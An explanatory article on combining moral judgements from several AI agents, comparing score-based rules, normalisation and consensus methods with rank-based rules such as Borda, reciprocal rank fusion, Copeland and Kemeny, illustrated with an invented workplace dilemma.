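# Combining moral judgements from several AI agents: score-based and rank-based fusion

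## What moral agents report and what a fusion rule must do with it

A fusion rule combines several agents' judgements on the same moral question into one ordering of the options, which may be actions, answers or single moral statements. An agent here is any source of moral judgements, whether a language model, a classifier, a human judge or a moral theory written as a formula. Score fusion combines the numbers that agents attach to the options, while rank fusion uses only the order in which each agent puts them. The two methods can rank different options first even when they start from the same judgements.

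The mathematics of fusion rules comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions, which Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered in eighteenth-century France. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, include combining several AI agents' inputs among the field's problems, alongside jury verdicts, expert forecasts and animal groups choosing a grazing spot. They call the complete list of individual judgements a profile, and define an aggregation rule as a function from profiles to a collective judgement. With moral agents, the profile is easiest to picture as a table with a row for each agent and a column for each option. A fusion rule has little else to work with, so it matters a good deal what the entries mean.

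### Who the agents are

Many of the AI systems in this field base their agents on moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that grew out of 2004 work by Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph. It holds that moral intuitions fall into a few distinct kinds, which people and cultures weigh differently. The standard list has five: care (concern for suffering), fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity (concern for purity and the sacred). Researchers later proposed liberty as a sixth and still dispute whether it is separate from the others.

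Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-Agent System and Combinatorial Fusion*, built one agent for each foundation by tuning five copies of a 12-billion-parameter language model on a public collection of about 114,000 prompts and responses with moral labels. Each tuned model answers the user's question. Another model then splits the answers into single moral claims, such as "Promoting intelligence should be prioritized", and a classifier gives every claim five scores, one per foundation. The moral judgements therefore come from the classifier, which scores the options that the tuned models supply. The classifier learned to predict which foundations a text belongs to, so its loyalty score, for example, may not measure how far a person who cares about loyalty would approve of the claim.

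An easier way to get an agent is to prompt a language model. *Value Entanglement* (2026) asked models to rate the morality of actions from -10 (most wrong) to 10 (most virtuous). Agents can also be ordinary classifiers. *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu, 2026) combined three conventional machine-learning classifiers with two fine-tuned language models to predict whether an action is clearly wrong. A panel can also include both people and models. For *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the researchers and three language models labelled a long list of values as moral or non-moral, without scoring them, and a value counted as moral if at least four of the five annotators labelled it that way.

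Moral theories can be represented in the same way. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, treat a theory as a function that gives every available action a number, its "choiceworthiness". They also give each theory a credence, a weight that expresses the support for, or confidence in, that theory.

### A running example

Suppose a colleague has made a serious mistake that harmed nobody. The options are to say nothing (R), raise it privately with the colleague (P), or report it (Q). Three agents, each named after the moral foundation it represents, score each option from 0 to 10, where higher means morally better. The case and the numbers are invented.

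| Agent | Say nothing (R) | Raise it privately (P) | Report it (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Fairness | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Authority | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

Anyone can derive ranks from these scores by sorting each row from highest to lowest. Loyalty ranks the options R, P, Q. Fairness and Authority both rank them Q, P, R. (Where an agent gives two options the same score, a common convention assigns each the average of the positions they share.)

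Sorting scores into ranks discards the size of the differences between options. Loyalty scores P 2 points below R and Q 8 points below P, but its ranks show each gap as one step. Fairness scores Q only a tenth of a point above P, and that gap also becomes one step. Nobody can recover the scores from the ranks. A rank also depends on which other options are available, since P is second only because one of the other two scored higher. Whether a score depends on the other options is determined by how the agent arrived at it.

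### What the numbers can mean

The sorting loses something of value only if the gaps meant something. In his classic paper *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers leave their purpose intact. Three levels of scale matter for fusing moral judgements.

At the lowest level, only the order of the numbers means anything, as in Stevens's example of the hardness of minerals. Any other numbers in the same order would serve equally well, which makes averages unreliable. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, point out that analysts often code the grades excellent, very good, good, fair and poor as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, although 10, 4, 3, 2, 1 would be equally valid if the grades express only an order. Suppose two agents grade two options, and one option gets "excellent" and "poor"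 while the other gets "very good" twice. Under the first coding the averages are 3 and 4, so the second option leads. Under the second coding they are 5.5 and 4, so the first option leads, although the agents' grades are the same.

Stevens thought that averaging such data was, strictly speaking, improper, but that it often led to fruitful results, and he saw no good purpose in banning it. He also noted that a common statistic for comparing rankings is based on the assumption that successive ranks are equally far apart. Averaging ranks requires the same assumption, so switching from scores to ranks does not remove the need for assumptions about distance.

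At the next level, differences within one agent's scores are meaningful. In Celsius, for example, the zero and the size of a degree are conventions, but one rise in temperature can still be twice as large as another. Multiplying all of an agent's scores by a positive number and adding a constant therefore loses no information. Halving Loyalty's scores and adding 1 gives 6, 5 and 1, and the step from P down to Q is still four times the step from R down to P. Similarly, subtracting 5 from each of Fairness's scores and multiplying by 10 turns 5.0, 5.9 and 6.0 into 0, 9 and 10. If the scores are meaningful only at this level, both versions of the Fairness row contain the same information, and it makes no sense to ask whether Loyalty or Fairness judges the case more strongly.

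That question has an answer only when differences are comparable between agents. Under the condition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, each agent may have its own zero point, but a change of unit must multiply everyone's scores by the same factor. Adding up scores requires only this. Changing one agent's zero point shifts the totals of all the options equally and leaves their order alone, but changing one agent's unit changes how much that agent's opinions count. Rules that compare levels, such as a rule that protects the agent worst served by the decision, also need a common zero. Dietrich and List's example of a sound average, several estimates of a temperature, works because all the forecasters use the same temperature scale. If one reported in Fahrenheit and the others in Celsius, the average would be meaningless.

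### Does a wide range mean a strong conviction?

Loyalty's scores run from 0 to 10, and Fairness's from 5 to 6. Loyalty may in fact find ten times as much at stake. Szabo and Modgil observe that a theory that forbids torture absolutely may give it a negative value ten times as large as a theory concerned with consequences would. If the two agents differ in this way, rescaling their scores to the same range would destroy information that the fusion rule ought to use.

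But the range may instead reflect a scoring habit. Most of the direct evidence comes from language models grading essays, chat responses and code, so it applies to moral judgements only by analogy. It shows that models use scales very differently. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how, on the same five-point scale, one judge may use all five values while another effectively uses three. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), scores bunched near the top of the scale and often tied. One model scored the preferred response of a pair strictly higher in only 16.9% of cases. When models scored the same response ten times, a fifth or more of the ratings differed from the most frequent one. A gap of a tenth of a point, like the one between Q and P in the Fairness row, could easily come from this kind of variation.

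The compression varies, so no single correction would work in every case. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared model judges with human graders of school essays. On essays from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination, the models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Of four other sets of essays, two showed clear compression, one showed none, and one showed the reverse, with the models spreading the scores out more than people did. A narrow range may therefore depend on the combination of judge and type of material.

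Rank order seems to be more reliable than the distances between scores. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) concludes that agreement on rank order is more stable than agreement on absolute scores. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model and a human rater ordered the items similarly (a rank correlation of 0.77), but the model reported a gap 2.8 times as large. The comparison was small, with one rater and 20 pairs, and nobody had validated either the model or the human. At least one of them was wrong about the size of the gap, which could not be detected from their agreement in rank. Results like these are a reason to be cautious about distances, but they do not establish that distances carry no information.

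A real difference in conviction and a difference in scale can produce identical tables, so the scores alone are not enough to tell them apart. Instructions that fix the ends of the scale, like those in *Value Entanglement*, help somewhat, though an agent may still avoid the extremes. One can also calibrate agents against human scores on cases where people agree, but such cases will be hardest to find on contested moral questions.

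Even the order in which an agent ranks its options should be checked. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, showed five language models pairs of short stories, each story violating a different moral principle, and recorded the probability with which the model called one or the other worse. They then tested whether the choices fitted any ranking. A model that calls A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A has no ranking. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking when the model only had to favour the ranking's order in each pair, and 8 did when it had to follow that order with a probability of at least nine tenths. Swapping which story came first changed the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging each model's choices over all its sets gave a clear ranking for four of the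 five models, but for three of those four it matched none of the rankings from the model's individual sets.

The models answered without reasoning first, and models that deliberate might do better. The finding still matters for fusion because an agent that scores options one at a time always produces a ranking. Numerical scores cannot form a cycle, so they hide an instability that pairwise questions would expose. It seems wise to ask each agent to compare the options in pairs, presenting each pair in both orders, before trusting its scores or ranks.

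### What the fusion is for

Even when it is clear what the numbers mean, the choice of fusion rule depends on the purpose. People fuse moral judgements for at least three purposes.

One purpose of fusion is to recover a correct answer. This assumes that a correct answer exists, as it does when the question is whether most people would call an action clearly wrong. Each agent's judgement is then an imperfect estimate of that answer, and fusion works by letting errors cancel. Condorcet's jury theorem covers the simplest case. If three agents judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as more such agents are added. If each is right less than half the time, adding agents makes the majority less reliable. The best rule for this purpose is the one that is most often right, and it may reasonably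 discount a judgement far from the rest. Dietrich and List recall Francis Galton's 1907 report on some 800 fairgoers who guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, and a few guesses of a million pounds would have left the median where it was. On this view, Loyalty's 0 for reporting the colleague could be a mistake.

If the aim is instead to represent plural values, a rule that discards outliers is a poor choice, because the outlier may be the profile's only record of a minority's view. Loyalty's 0 should therefore leave some trace in the result. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of attempts to make models reflect a variety of human views, describes the field as treating disagreement as part of the target and not as noise to average away. It distinguishes covering the range of views that people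 hold, answering faithfully from one specified perspective, and matching the proportions in which a population holds its views. In its invented example, 50% of people want many more car-free streets, 30% want them with exemptions and 20% want no change, so a rule that returns only the most popular answer leaves out half the population. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) goes further and argues that where facts cannot resolve a conflict of values, the conflict should stay visible in the deliberation.

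Sometimes a group still has to act, and then the strength of its members' views matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that, for a choice between two options, simple majority rule does not in general maximise total utility when some people have more at stake than others, but a weighted majority does if each person's weight is proportional to their stake. Counting preferences is therefore enough when stakes are equal, but with unequal stakes the rule needs differences that are comparable between agents, which is the most demanding of the three levels of measurement.

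The remaining purpose is to act when unsure which moral theory is right. There may be a single decision-maker, who weights each theory by their credence in it. Suppose one theory has a credence of 0.9 and slightly favours an action, while another has a credence of 0.1 and condemns it. A rule that uses only the order of preference always follows the first theory, while a rule that uses the scores follows the second once its objection is more than nine times as large as the first theory's approval. Many people would want a small chance of a grave wrong to count in this way, but comparing the scores requires a common unit, which the two theories may not have. It also lets a theory with very little credence decide the outcome if its scores are large enough. Szabo and Modgil also use credences to represent the share of a population that supports each theory. The arithmetic is the same, although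 a group that disagrees and a person who is unsure may have different reasons to accept the outcome.

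## Combining scores: averages, normalisation and their alternatives

Every rule for score fusion works down the columns of the table. It turns the scores that the agents gave an option into one number, and the option with the highest number comes first. If n agents give an option the scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, the common rules are:

- mean: (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n
- weighted mean: w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights are not negative and add up to 1
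- median: the middle score after sorting, or the average of the two middle scores if n is even
- product: s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ
- minimum: the smallest of the n scores

On the example of the colleague's mistake, the rules that need no weights disagree three ways.

| Rule | Say nothing (R) | Raise it privately (P) | Report it (Q) | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.67 | 6.60 | 4.00 | R |
| Median | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 | Q |
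| Product | 250 | 278.5 | 0 | P |
| Minimum | 5.0 | 5.9 | 0 | P |

### What each rule assumes

The mean ranks R first, with a total of 20.0 against 19.8 for P and 12.0 for Q, even though two of the three agents put R last. Loyalty scores R 2 points above P, while Fairness and Authority each score P 0.9 points above R, a combined 1.8. Averaging counts a point from one agent as equal to a point from any other, so the agents' scores need a common unit.

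*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), which presents a method for combining ratings from language models, points out that the plain mean ignores two differences between judges. Some judges distinguish good items from bad ones better than others, and judges place the boundaries between ratings differently, so a 4 from a lenient judge may describe a worse item than a 4 from a strict one. Uniform leniency only shifts a judge's zero point, which is harmless if every judge scores every option. Problems arise when a judge stretches one part of the scale and squeezes another, or when some judges skip some options.

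A weighted mean lets some agents count for more. The weights may reflect credence in a moral theory, an agent's reliability, or how much an agent's scores differ from the others'. Suppose Loyalty has weight w and the other two agents share the rest equally. Then R wins if w is above about 0.31, P wins if it is between about 0.012 and 0.31, and Q wins below that. Equal weighting gives Loyalty a weight of one third, just above the threshold for R, so P would win if Loyalty's weight were 0.30.

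The median only requires that scores from different agents can be ranked against each other. A 6 from one agent must be higher than a 5 from another, but the distances between scores need not mean anything. However, the median can ignore an agent completely. Fairness and Authority give identical scores, so the middle score in every column is theirs, and Q would still win if Loyalty had scored it at −1,000. Whether this is desirable depends on the purpose of the fusion.

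When scores are multiplied, the ranking of two options depends on the ratios between their scores. Loyalty scores R 1.25 times as high as P. The other two agents each score P 1.18 times as high as R, which gives a combined ratio of 1.18 × 1.18, or about 1.39. This is larger than 1.25, so P has the higher product. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, note that the product ranks options in the same order as the sum of the scores' logarithms. A rise from 1 to 2 therefore counts as much as a rise from 50 to 100, and raising a low score helps an option more than raising a high score by the same amount.

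One advantage of the product is that agents need no common unit. If Fairness multiplied all its scores by 10, every option's product would grow tenfold and the order would stay the same. But the product depends on where the scale's zero lies, and the order by mean does not. Adding 30 to every score in the table does not change the order by mean, but it moves R ahead of P into first place by product (49,000 against about 48,975). On a scale from -10 to 10, like the one in *Value Entanglement*, the product makes no sense, since two scores of -5 multiply to +25. A single zero also makes an option's whole product zero, as Loyalty's score does for Q. To avoid such problems, Moore and colleagues use only values of 1 or more. Adding 1 to every score in the example meets that condition and leaves P first.

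The minimum ranks options by their lowest score, so P wins because its lowest score, 5.9, is the highest of the three. This rule compares score levels across agents, so their scales need a common zero. If Fairness and Authority had used a scale that started 10 points higher, Loyalty's score would be the lowest for every option, and R would win.

### Normalisation

Averaging selected R because Loyalty's scores spanned 10 points and each other agent's scores spanned 1. Normalisation removes such differences before the scores are added, and two methods are common.

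Min-max normalisation rescales each agent's scores separately. It subtracts the agent's lowest score from each of its scores, then divides by the difference between its highest and lowest scores. The agent's lowest-scoring option then has 0 and its highest-scoring option has 1. For Fairness, the lowest score is 5.0 and the range is 1.0, so P's score of 5.9 becomes (5.9 − 5.0) / 1.0 = 0.9.

Variance normalisation also takes each agent separately:

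1. Compute the mean of the agent's scores. For Loyalty it is (10 + 8 + 0) / 3 = 6.
2. Subtract the mean from each score, which gives 4, 2 and -6.
3. Square these differences and average the squares to get the variance: (16 + 4 + 36) / 3 = 18.67.
4. Take the square root to get the standard deviation, 4.32, and divide each difference from step 2 by it.

Every agent's scores now have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For Fairness and Authority, the mean is 5.63 and the standard deviation is 0.45.

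| | R | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, min-max | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Fairness and Authority, min-max (each) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Total, min-max | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Loyalty, variance | 0.93 | 0.46 | -1.39 |
| Fairness and Authority, variance (each) | -1.41 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Total, variance | -1.89 | 1.65 | 0.24 |

Both methods put P first and move R from first place to last by reweighting the agents. Dividing Loyalty's scores by 10 and everyone else's by 1 produces the same order as a weighted mean in which Loyalty has a weight of 1/21, or about 5%. Variance normalisation also gives Loyalty about 5%. Both weights are well inside the range in which P wins. Normalising therefore shifts influence from agents that use a wide range of scores to agents that use a narrow one.

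The two methods can give different results when there are more options, because min-max normalisation depends only on an agent's highest and lowest scores, while variance normalisation depends on all of them. Suppose one agent scores a single option 10 and nine options 0, and another scores five options 10 and five 0. After min-max normalisation, the gap between the top and bottom scores is 1 for both agents. After variance normalisation, it is 3.3 for the first agent and 2 for the second, so an agent that singles out one option has more influence on that option's combined score. Some philosophers defend equal variance as a way to give moral theories equal influence when they share no scale.

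Normalising is useful because, in a raw average, an agent whose scores have a larger standard deviation has more influence for no good reason. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models' scores tended to have different means and standard deviations from the experts' scores. The researchers regard the models' numbers as inaccurate in themselves but useful for ranking, and note that one can shift and stretch them to fit the human scale.

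But normalisation treats a narrow range of scores the same way whether it reflects a scoring habit or indifference. An agent that scores three options 5.9, 5.9 and 6.0 may see almost no moral difference between them, yet min-max turns its scores into 0, 0 and 1, the widest gap the method allows. The language models' scores in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* bunched together and varied between runs, and normalising scores like these could easily amplify noise. If an agent gives every option the same score, both methods divide by zero. The usual remedy is to give all its options the same normalised score, so that the agent has no effect on the order.

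A milder version of min-max uses the ends of the scale given to the agents instead of their own lowest and highest scores. In the example, this only divides every score by 10, and R still wins. It is useful when agents score on different scales, say 1 to 5 and 0 to 100, but it assumes that an agent would express the same judgement on any scale. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by having GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen scales, with the criteria and the rest of the prompt unchanged, and converting all scores to a range of 0 to 100. Of the converted scores, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from those given on a scale of 0 to 5, and 5.7% differed by more than 20.

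Some scales did worse than others, such as one from 0.74 to 1.48, on which 24% of the scores differed by more than 10 points. Tasks that called for judgement, such as grading writing, were more sensitive than tasks with a checkable answer (19.9% against 11.8%). This suggests that moral scoring might be sensitive too, although Kim and colleagues did not test it. Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the differences, but it still seems safer to give all agents the same conventional scale than to rely on converting the scores afterwards.

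### Looking for the closest consensus

Another approach to fusion is to look for the set of scores that lies closest to what all the agents reported. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, use it to combine value systems, which record how strongly someone prefers one value to another and how far they think an action promotes each value. They choose the consensus c that minimises the distance

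U_p = [ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ |sᵢⱼ − cⱼ|^p ]^(1/p)

where sᵢⱼ is agent i's score for item j, cⱼ is the consensus score for that item, wᵢ is the agent's weight, and p is any number from 1 upwards. Mathematicians call this an ℓp-regression problem.

The exponent p determines how much one large disagreement counts relative to many small ones. If p is 1, a consensus that is 6 points from one agent's score counts the same as one that is 1 point from each of six agents' scores. If p is 2, the large disagreement adds 36 to the total and the six small ones add 6 between them. Higher values of p therefore pull the consensus towards outliers. With equal weights, p = 1 gives the median of each item's scores. At p = 2 the consensus is the weighted mean, as the 2022 paper proves. As p goes to infinity, only the largest disagreement counts, so the consensus is halfway between the highest and lowest scores, whatever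 the weights.

In the running example, changing p is enough to put each of the three options first.

| p | R | P | Q | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 | Q |
| 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.32 | 4.8 | P |
| 2 | 6.67 | 6.60 | 4.0 | R |
| ∞ | 7.5 | 6.95 | 3.0 | R |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement with the consensus, and p = ∞ egalitarian, because it minimises the disagreement of the agent furthest from the consensus. These labels can mislead, because they refer to the distance between the consensus scores and the agents' scores, not to how well each agent likes the winning option. In the example, p = ∞ selects R, the last choice of two agents, while the minimum rule selects P. Many people would take the utilitarian criterion to be the largest total score, which corresponds to p = 2. The labels fit better when the consensus scores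 are the intended result, as they are for a value system.

For their main illustration, the researchers treated 34 European countries as agents. They measured each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of survey respondents who consider religion important, so a score above 0.5 favours religiosity. A later paper, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), gives the fuller results. With countries weighted by population, the consensus was 0.444 at p = 1, 0.495 at p = 2, 0.521 at p = 3 and 0.580 at p = ∞. The preferred value changed from permissiveness to religiosity between p = 2 and p = 3. The figure at p = ∞ is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and the Czech Republic (0.22), so neither the other 32 countries nor the population weights affected it.

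The 2024 paper also combined rankings of five values, estimated for 795 participants in a Dutch municipality's consultation on energy policy. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness tied for first place with protecting nature and the landscape. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness alone came first. At p = ∞, all five values tied at position 3, the middle of the ranking, so the consensus contained no information about what people preferred. The consensus at p = 1 also lost information when the researchers combined participants' views on which values supported which policy. About 45% connected leadership with the option of letting the municipality take charge, but no connection had a majority, so the consensus included none of them.

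The same p can also represent different degrees of compromise from one dataset to another. Lera-Leri and colleagues compute the p at which the consensus is equally far from its two extremes. It was about 3 for the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 for the European data. They advise decision-makers to plot these distances for their own data before choosing p. This seems sensible, but someone who sees the results first could choose the p that gives the answer they want.

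### Do people prefer the largest sum or the largest product?

The sum, the product and the minimum also belong to a single family, though a different one from ℓp-regression. The family's standard rule replaces each score s with s^(1−α) / (1−α) and adds up the results. The parameter α measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the rule is the sum, as α approaches 1 it orders the options as the product does, and as α goes to infinity it approaches the minimum. In the running example, P has already overtaken R at α = 0.5, where the rule amounts to adding up square roots and P leads by 7.69 to 7.63.

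Moore and colleagues tested which of these rules matches people's idea of a good compromise. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals that would benefit three equal-sized groups by different amounts. The benefits were shorter waits, less travel, longer lives or cheaper medical visits. In one scenario, the first proposal cut the cost of a visit by $51 for one group and $1 for each of the others, the second cut it by $1, $101 and $101, and the third cut it by $51 for everyone. The second proposal has the largest sum (203, against 153 for the third), but the third has the largest product (132,651, against 10,201 for the second).

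The researchers generated 19,657 scenarios with benefits of 1, 51 or 101 and found 162 in which the proposal with the largest sum was not the one with the largest product. They set 18 of these in each of the four contexts and showed every version to three people, for 216 responses. When participants saw only the numbers, 116 (54%) chose the proposal with the largest product and 37 (17%) chose the one with the largest sum. Guessing would give each about 33%. When participants saw charts, between 145 and 165 of 216 chose the proposal with the largest product and between 24 and 38 chose the one with the largest sum. The charts did not simply steer people towards the largest product, because one group saw only a chart in which the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area, and that group also preferred the proposal with the largest product.

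The evidence is fairly strong against the plain sum but weaker for the product specifically. Moore and colleagues also compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the product's choice wherever the two methods differed, but at two moderate settings of the penalty both methods always chose the same proposal. Participants may therefore have been adding up the benefits and marking down unequal proposals. Those who saw no charts seem to have found the task hard, since only 56 of 132 responses picked the best proposal when the sum and the product agreed on it. The participants were all US adults who had passed a chart-reading test that about four-fifths of applicants failed. Their task was to divide benefits between groups, and they might think differently about combining moral judgements.

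The sum and the product rarely disagree in existing datasets. The closest dataset to moral fusion is Value Kaleidoscope, which lists the values, rights and duties relevant to a situation, how relevant each one is, and whether it supports the action. When each value is treated as an agent and its relevance as a weight, the sum and the product give different verdicts in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, about 1.5%. In one of these cases, a man wants to patch up a friend's relationship by sending flowers to the friend's girlfriend in the friend's name, which the sum opposes and the product supports. The rate of disagreement depends heavily on the numbers used, and rose to 17% in scenarios with random benefits between 1 and 101.

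### Reading a score from a language model

All these rules start from one score per agent and option, and a language model's score can be computed in more than one way. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each score it could write. One can use the most probable score, which is usually the one the model writes, or the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. For example, a model that gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4 has an expected score of 4.4. Using expected scores reduces ties, because two options that would both receive a written 4 may have different expected scores.

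A third possibility is to keep each judge's whole probability distribution over scores. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, give an example with scores from 1 to 3. One judge gives 1 and 3 a probability of a half each, and another is certain of 2. Both have an expected score of 2, even though the first is split between the extremes. That difference could matter a good deal for moral questions.

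Keeping the distributions helps only if the fusion rule uses them. Averaging them with fixed weights and then taking the expected score gives the same result as averaging the expected scores. Liu and colleagues instead use a logarithmic pool, which raises the probability each judge gives to a score to the power of that judge's weight, multiplies the results across judges, and rescales the products to add up to 1. This is the product rule applied to probabilities, and it has the same weakness, that one judge can veto a score by giving it a probability near zero. Suppose two judges give 5 a probability of 0.9 and 4 a probability of 0.1, while a third gives them 0.001 and 0.999. The probability of 5 is then 0.60 under a plain average but 0.30 under an equally weighted logarithmic pool.

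JudgeMoE is meant to limit this problem by training a small network on human scores to set the judges' weights separately for each item. The researchers tested it with six small language models as judges, on summaries, dialogue, helpfulness, reasoning and translation, none of them moral tasks. They used five datasets with two scales each, which made ten test conditions. JudgeMoE's fused scores had an average rank correlation of 0.383 with the human scores, against 0.304 for a logarithmic pool with equal weights. The best single judge in each condition averaged 0.341, but ten conditions were too few to establish that JudgeMoE was better. With six more conditions added, JudgeMoE beat the best single judge by 0.039 on average and in 12 of the 16 conditions, which is unlikely to be chance.

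Both methods pool whole distributions, so the comparison with equal weights shows the value of adjusting the weights. Liu and colleagues also tested different ways of reading a score. Versions of the system given only the most probable scores reached a correlation of 0.263, those given only the expected scores reached 0.310, and those given both reached 0.367. Adding summaries of the probabilities, such as how spread out they were, raised the correlation to 0.378, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Most of the benefit therefore seems to be available from recording two numbers per judgement, the most probable score and the expected score, provided that the model's probabilities are accessible.

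The veto also appeared in practice, on translations scored from 1 to 5. The equally weighted pool had a correlation of 0.002 and JudgeMoE 0.038, while the best single judge reached 0.141. The researchers traced much of the poor result to one weak judge. When they retrained the system with only the two judges that had done best on separate validation data, the correlation rose to 0.165.

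## Combining ranks: average rank, pairwise majorities and consensus orderings

In the running example, Loyalty ranks the options R, P, Q, while Fairness and Authority both rank them Q, P, R. Rank fusion uses only these three orderings. A rule can combine the options' positions, or it can compare the options two at a time and count how many agents prefer each one.

### Adding up positions

The Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and adds up the points across agents. It always produces the same order as the average rank. If there are m options, an option in position r has m − r options below it, so the total from n agents who place it in positions r₁, r₂, …, rₙ is

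(m − r₁) + (m − r₂) + … + (m − rₙ) = n × (m − average rank)

Since n and m are the same for every option, more points always mean a lower (better) average rank. In the example, Q gets no points from Loyalty and 2 from each of the other agents, for a total of 4. P has 3 points and R has 2, so the average ranks are 1.67 for Q, 2 for P and 2.33 for R.

Agents can have weights here too. If Loyalty has weight w and the other two agents share the rest equally, R gets 2w points and Q gets 2(1 − w). P always gets 1 point because every agent ranks it second. Q wins when w is below one half, and R wins when w is above one half. P never wins outright, although it won at many weights under the weighted mean of scores.

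Much of the practical experience with rank fusion comes from metasearch, which merges the result lists of several search engines. In *Models for Metasearch*, Aslam and Montague weighted each engine's Borda points by its accuracy on other queries. The merged list was better than the best single engine's on three of four collections. The weights helped most on the collection where the engines differed most in quality. The method also did about as well as a standard method that needed the engines' relevance scores, which is encouraging for combining agents whose scales are hard to compare.

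Reciprocal rank fusion also comes from search. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, gave each option the score

1/(k + r₁) + 1/(k + r₂) + … + 1/(k + rₙ)

where k is a constant that they set at 60. A small k favours options with a few very high positions. At k = 0, a first place is worth twice as much as a second place, but at k = 60 it is worth only 1.6% more. In the example, Q scores 1/63 + 1/61 + 1/61, or 0.04866, against 0.04839 for P and 0.04814 for R. Q comes first whatever the value of k, but R overtakes P for second place when k is below 1, since Loyalty's first place then counts for a great deal.

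With so few options, k = 60 makes the rule almost a Borda count, because the steps between neighbouring positions are nearly equal. The main difference is that it breaks Borda's ties. For example, an option with a first and a third place beats one with two second places, by 0.032266 to 0.032258. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 in a pilot study that merged 30 search systems, and the choice was not critical. Their accuracy measure was 0.207 at k = 0, 0.215 at k = 60 and 0.210 at k = 500. Those lists were long, so we have no particular reason to think that 60 is also a good value for ranking three or four moral options.

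### Counting majorities

A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority of agents prefers to each of the others in pairwise comparison. In the example it is Q, which two of the three agents prefer to P and two prefer to R. Copeland's rule extends this idea to a full ordering. If n(a, b) is the number of agents who rank a above b, then

Copeland score of a = the number of options b for which n(a, b) > n(b, a)

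Some versions of the Copeland score add half a point for each tied pair. A Condorcet winner beats all m − 1 other options, so it always has the highest score.

| Rule | Say nothing (R) | Raise it privately (P) | Report it (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Copeland | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, k = 60 | 0.04814 | 0.04839 | 0.04866 |

All three rules give the order Q, P, R, as the median of the scores did.

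Counting pairwise majorities treats every preference as equally strong. An agent that ranks a first and b last adds one to n(a, b), and so does an agent that ranks them ninth and tenth. Cormack and colleagues found that reciprocal rank fusion did better than a method that sorted documents by pairwise majority in all seven of their comparisons, and they suspected that this equal weighting was the reason. In reciprocal rank fusion, one or two systems can lift a document by ranking it very highly, whereas in a pairwise count a majority with weak preferences can overrule them.

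Majorities can also fail to produce an order. Suppose Loyalty still ranks the options R, P, Q, but Fairness now ranks them P, Q, R and Authority ranks them Q, R, P.

- Loyalty and Authority prefer R to P.
- Loyalty and Fairness prefer P to Q.
- Fairness and Authority prefer Q to R.

Each agent's ranking is coherent, but the majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Every option has one first, one second and one third place, so all three have 3 Borda points, a Copeland score of 1 and the same reciprocal-rank score for any k. Because the profile is symmetrical, no rule that treats all agents alike and all options alike can pick a single winner. Something outside the ranks has to break the tie, such as the original scores, a human decision or chance.

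### Kemeny's rule

John Kemeny proposed in 1959 to look for the whole ordering that disagrees least with the agents. The distance between two rankings, known as the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs of options that they put in opposite orders. Kemeny's rule chooses the ordering C that minimises

d(C, ranking 1) + d(C, ranking 2) + … + d(C, ranking n)

In the running example, the order Q, P, R matches Fairness and Authority and differs from Loyalty on all three pairs, for a total of 3. The other five orderings have totals of 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. In the symmetrical cycle, the agents' three rankings each total 4, and the other three orderings each total 5.

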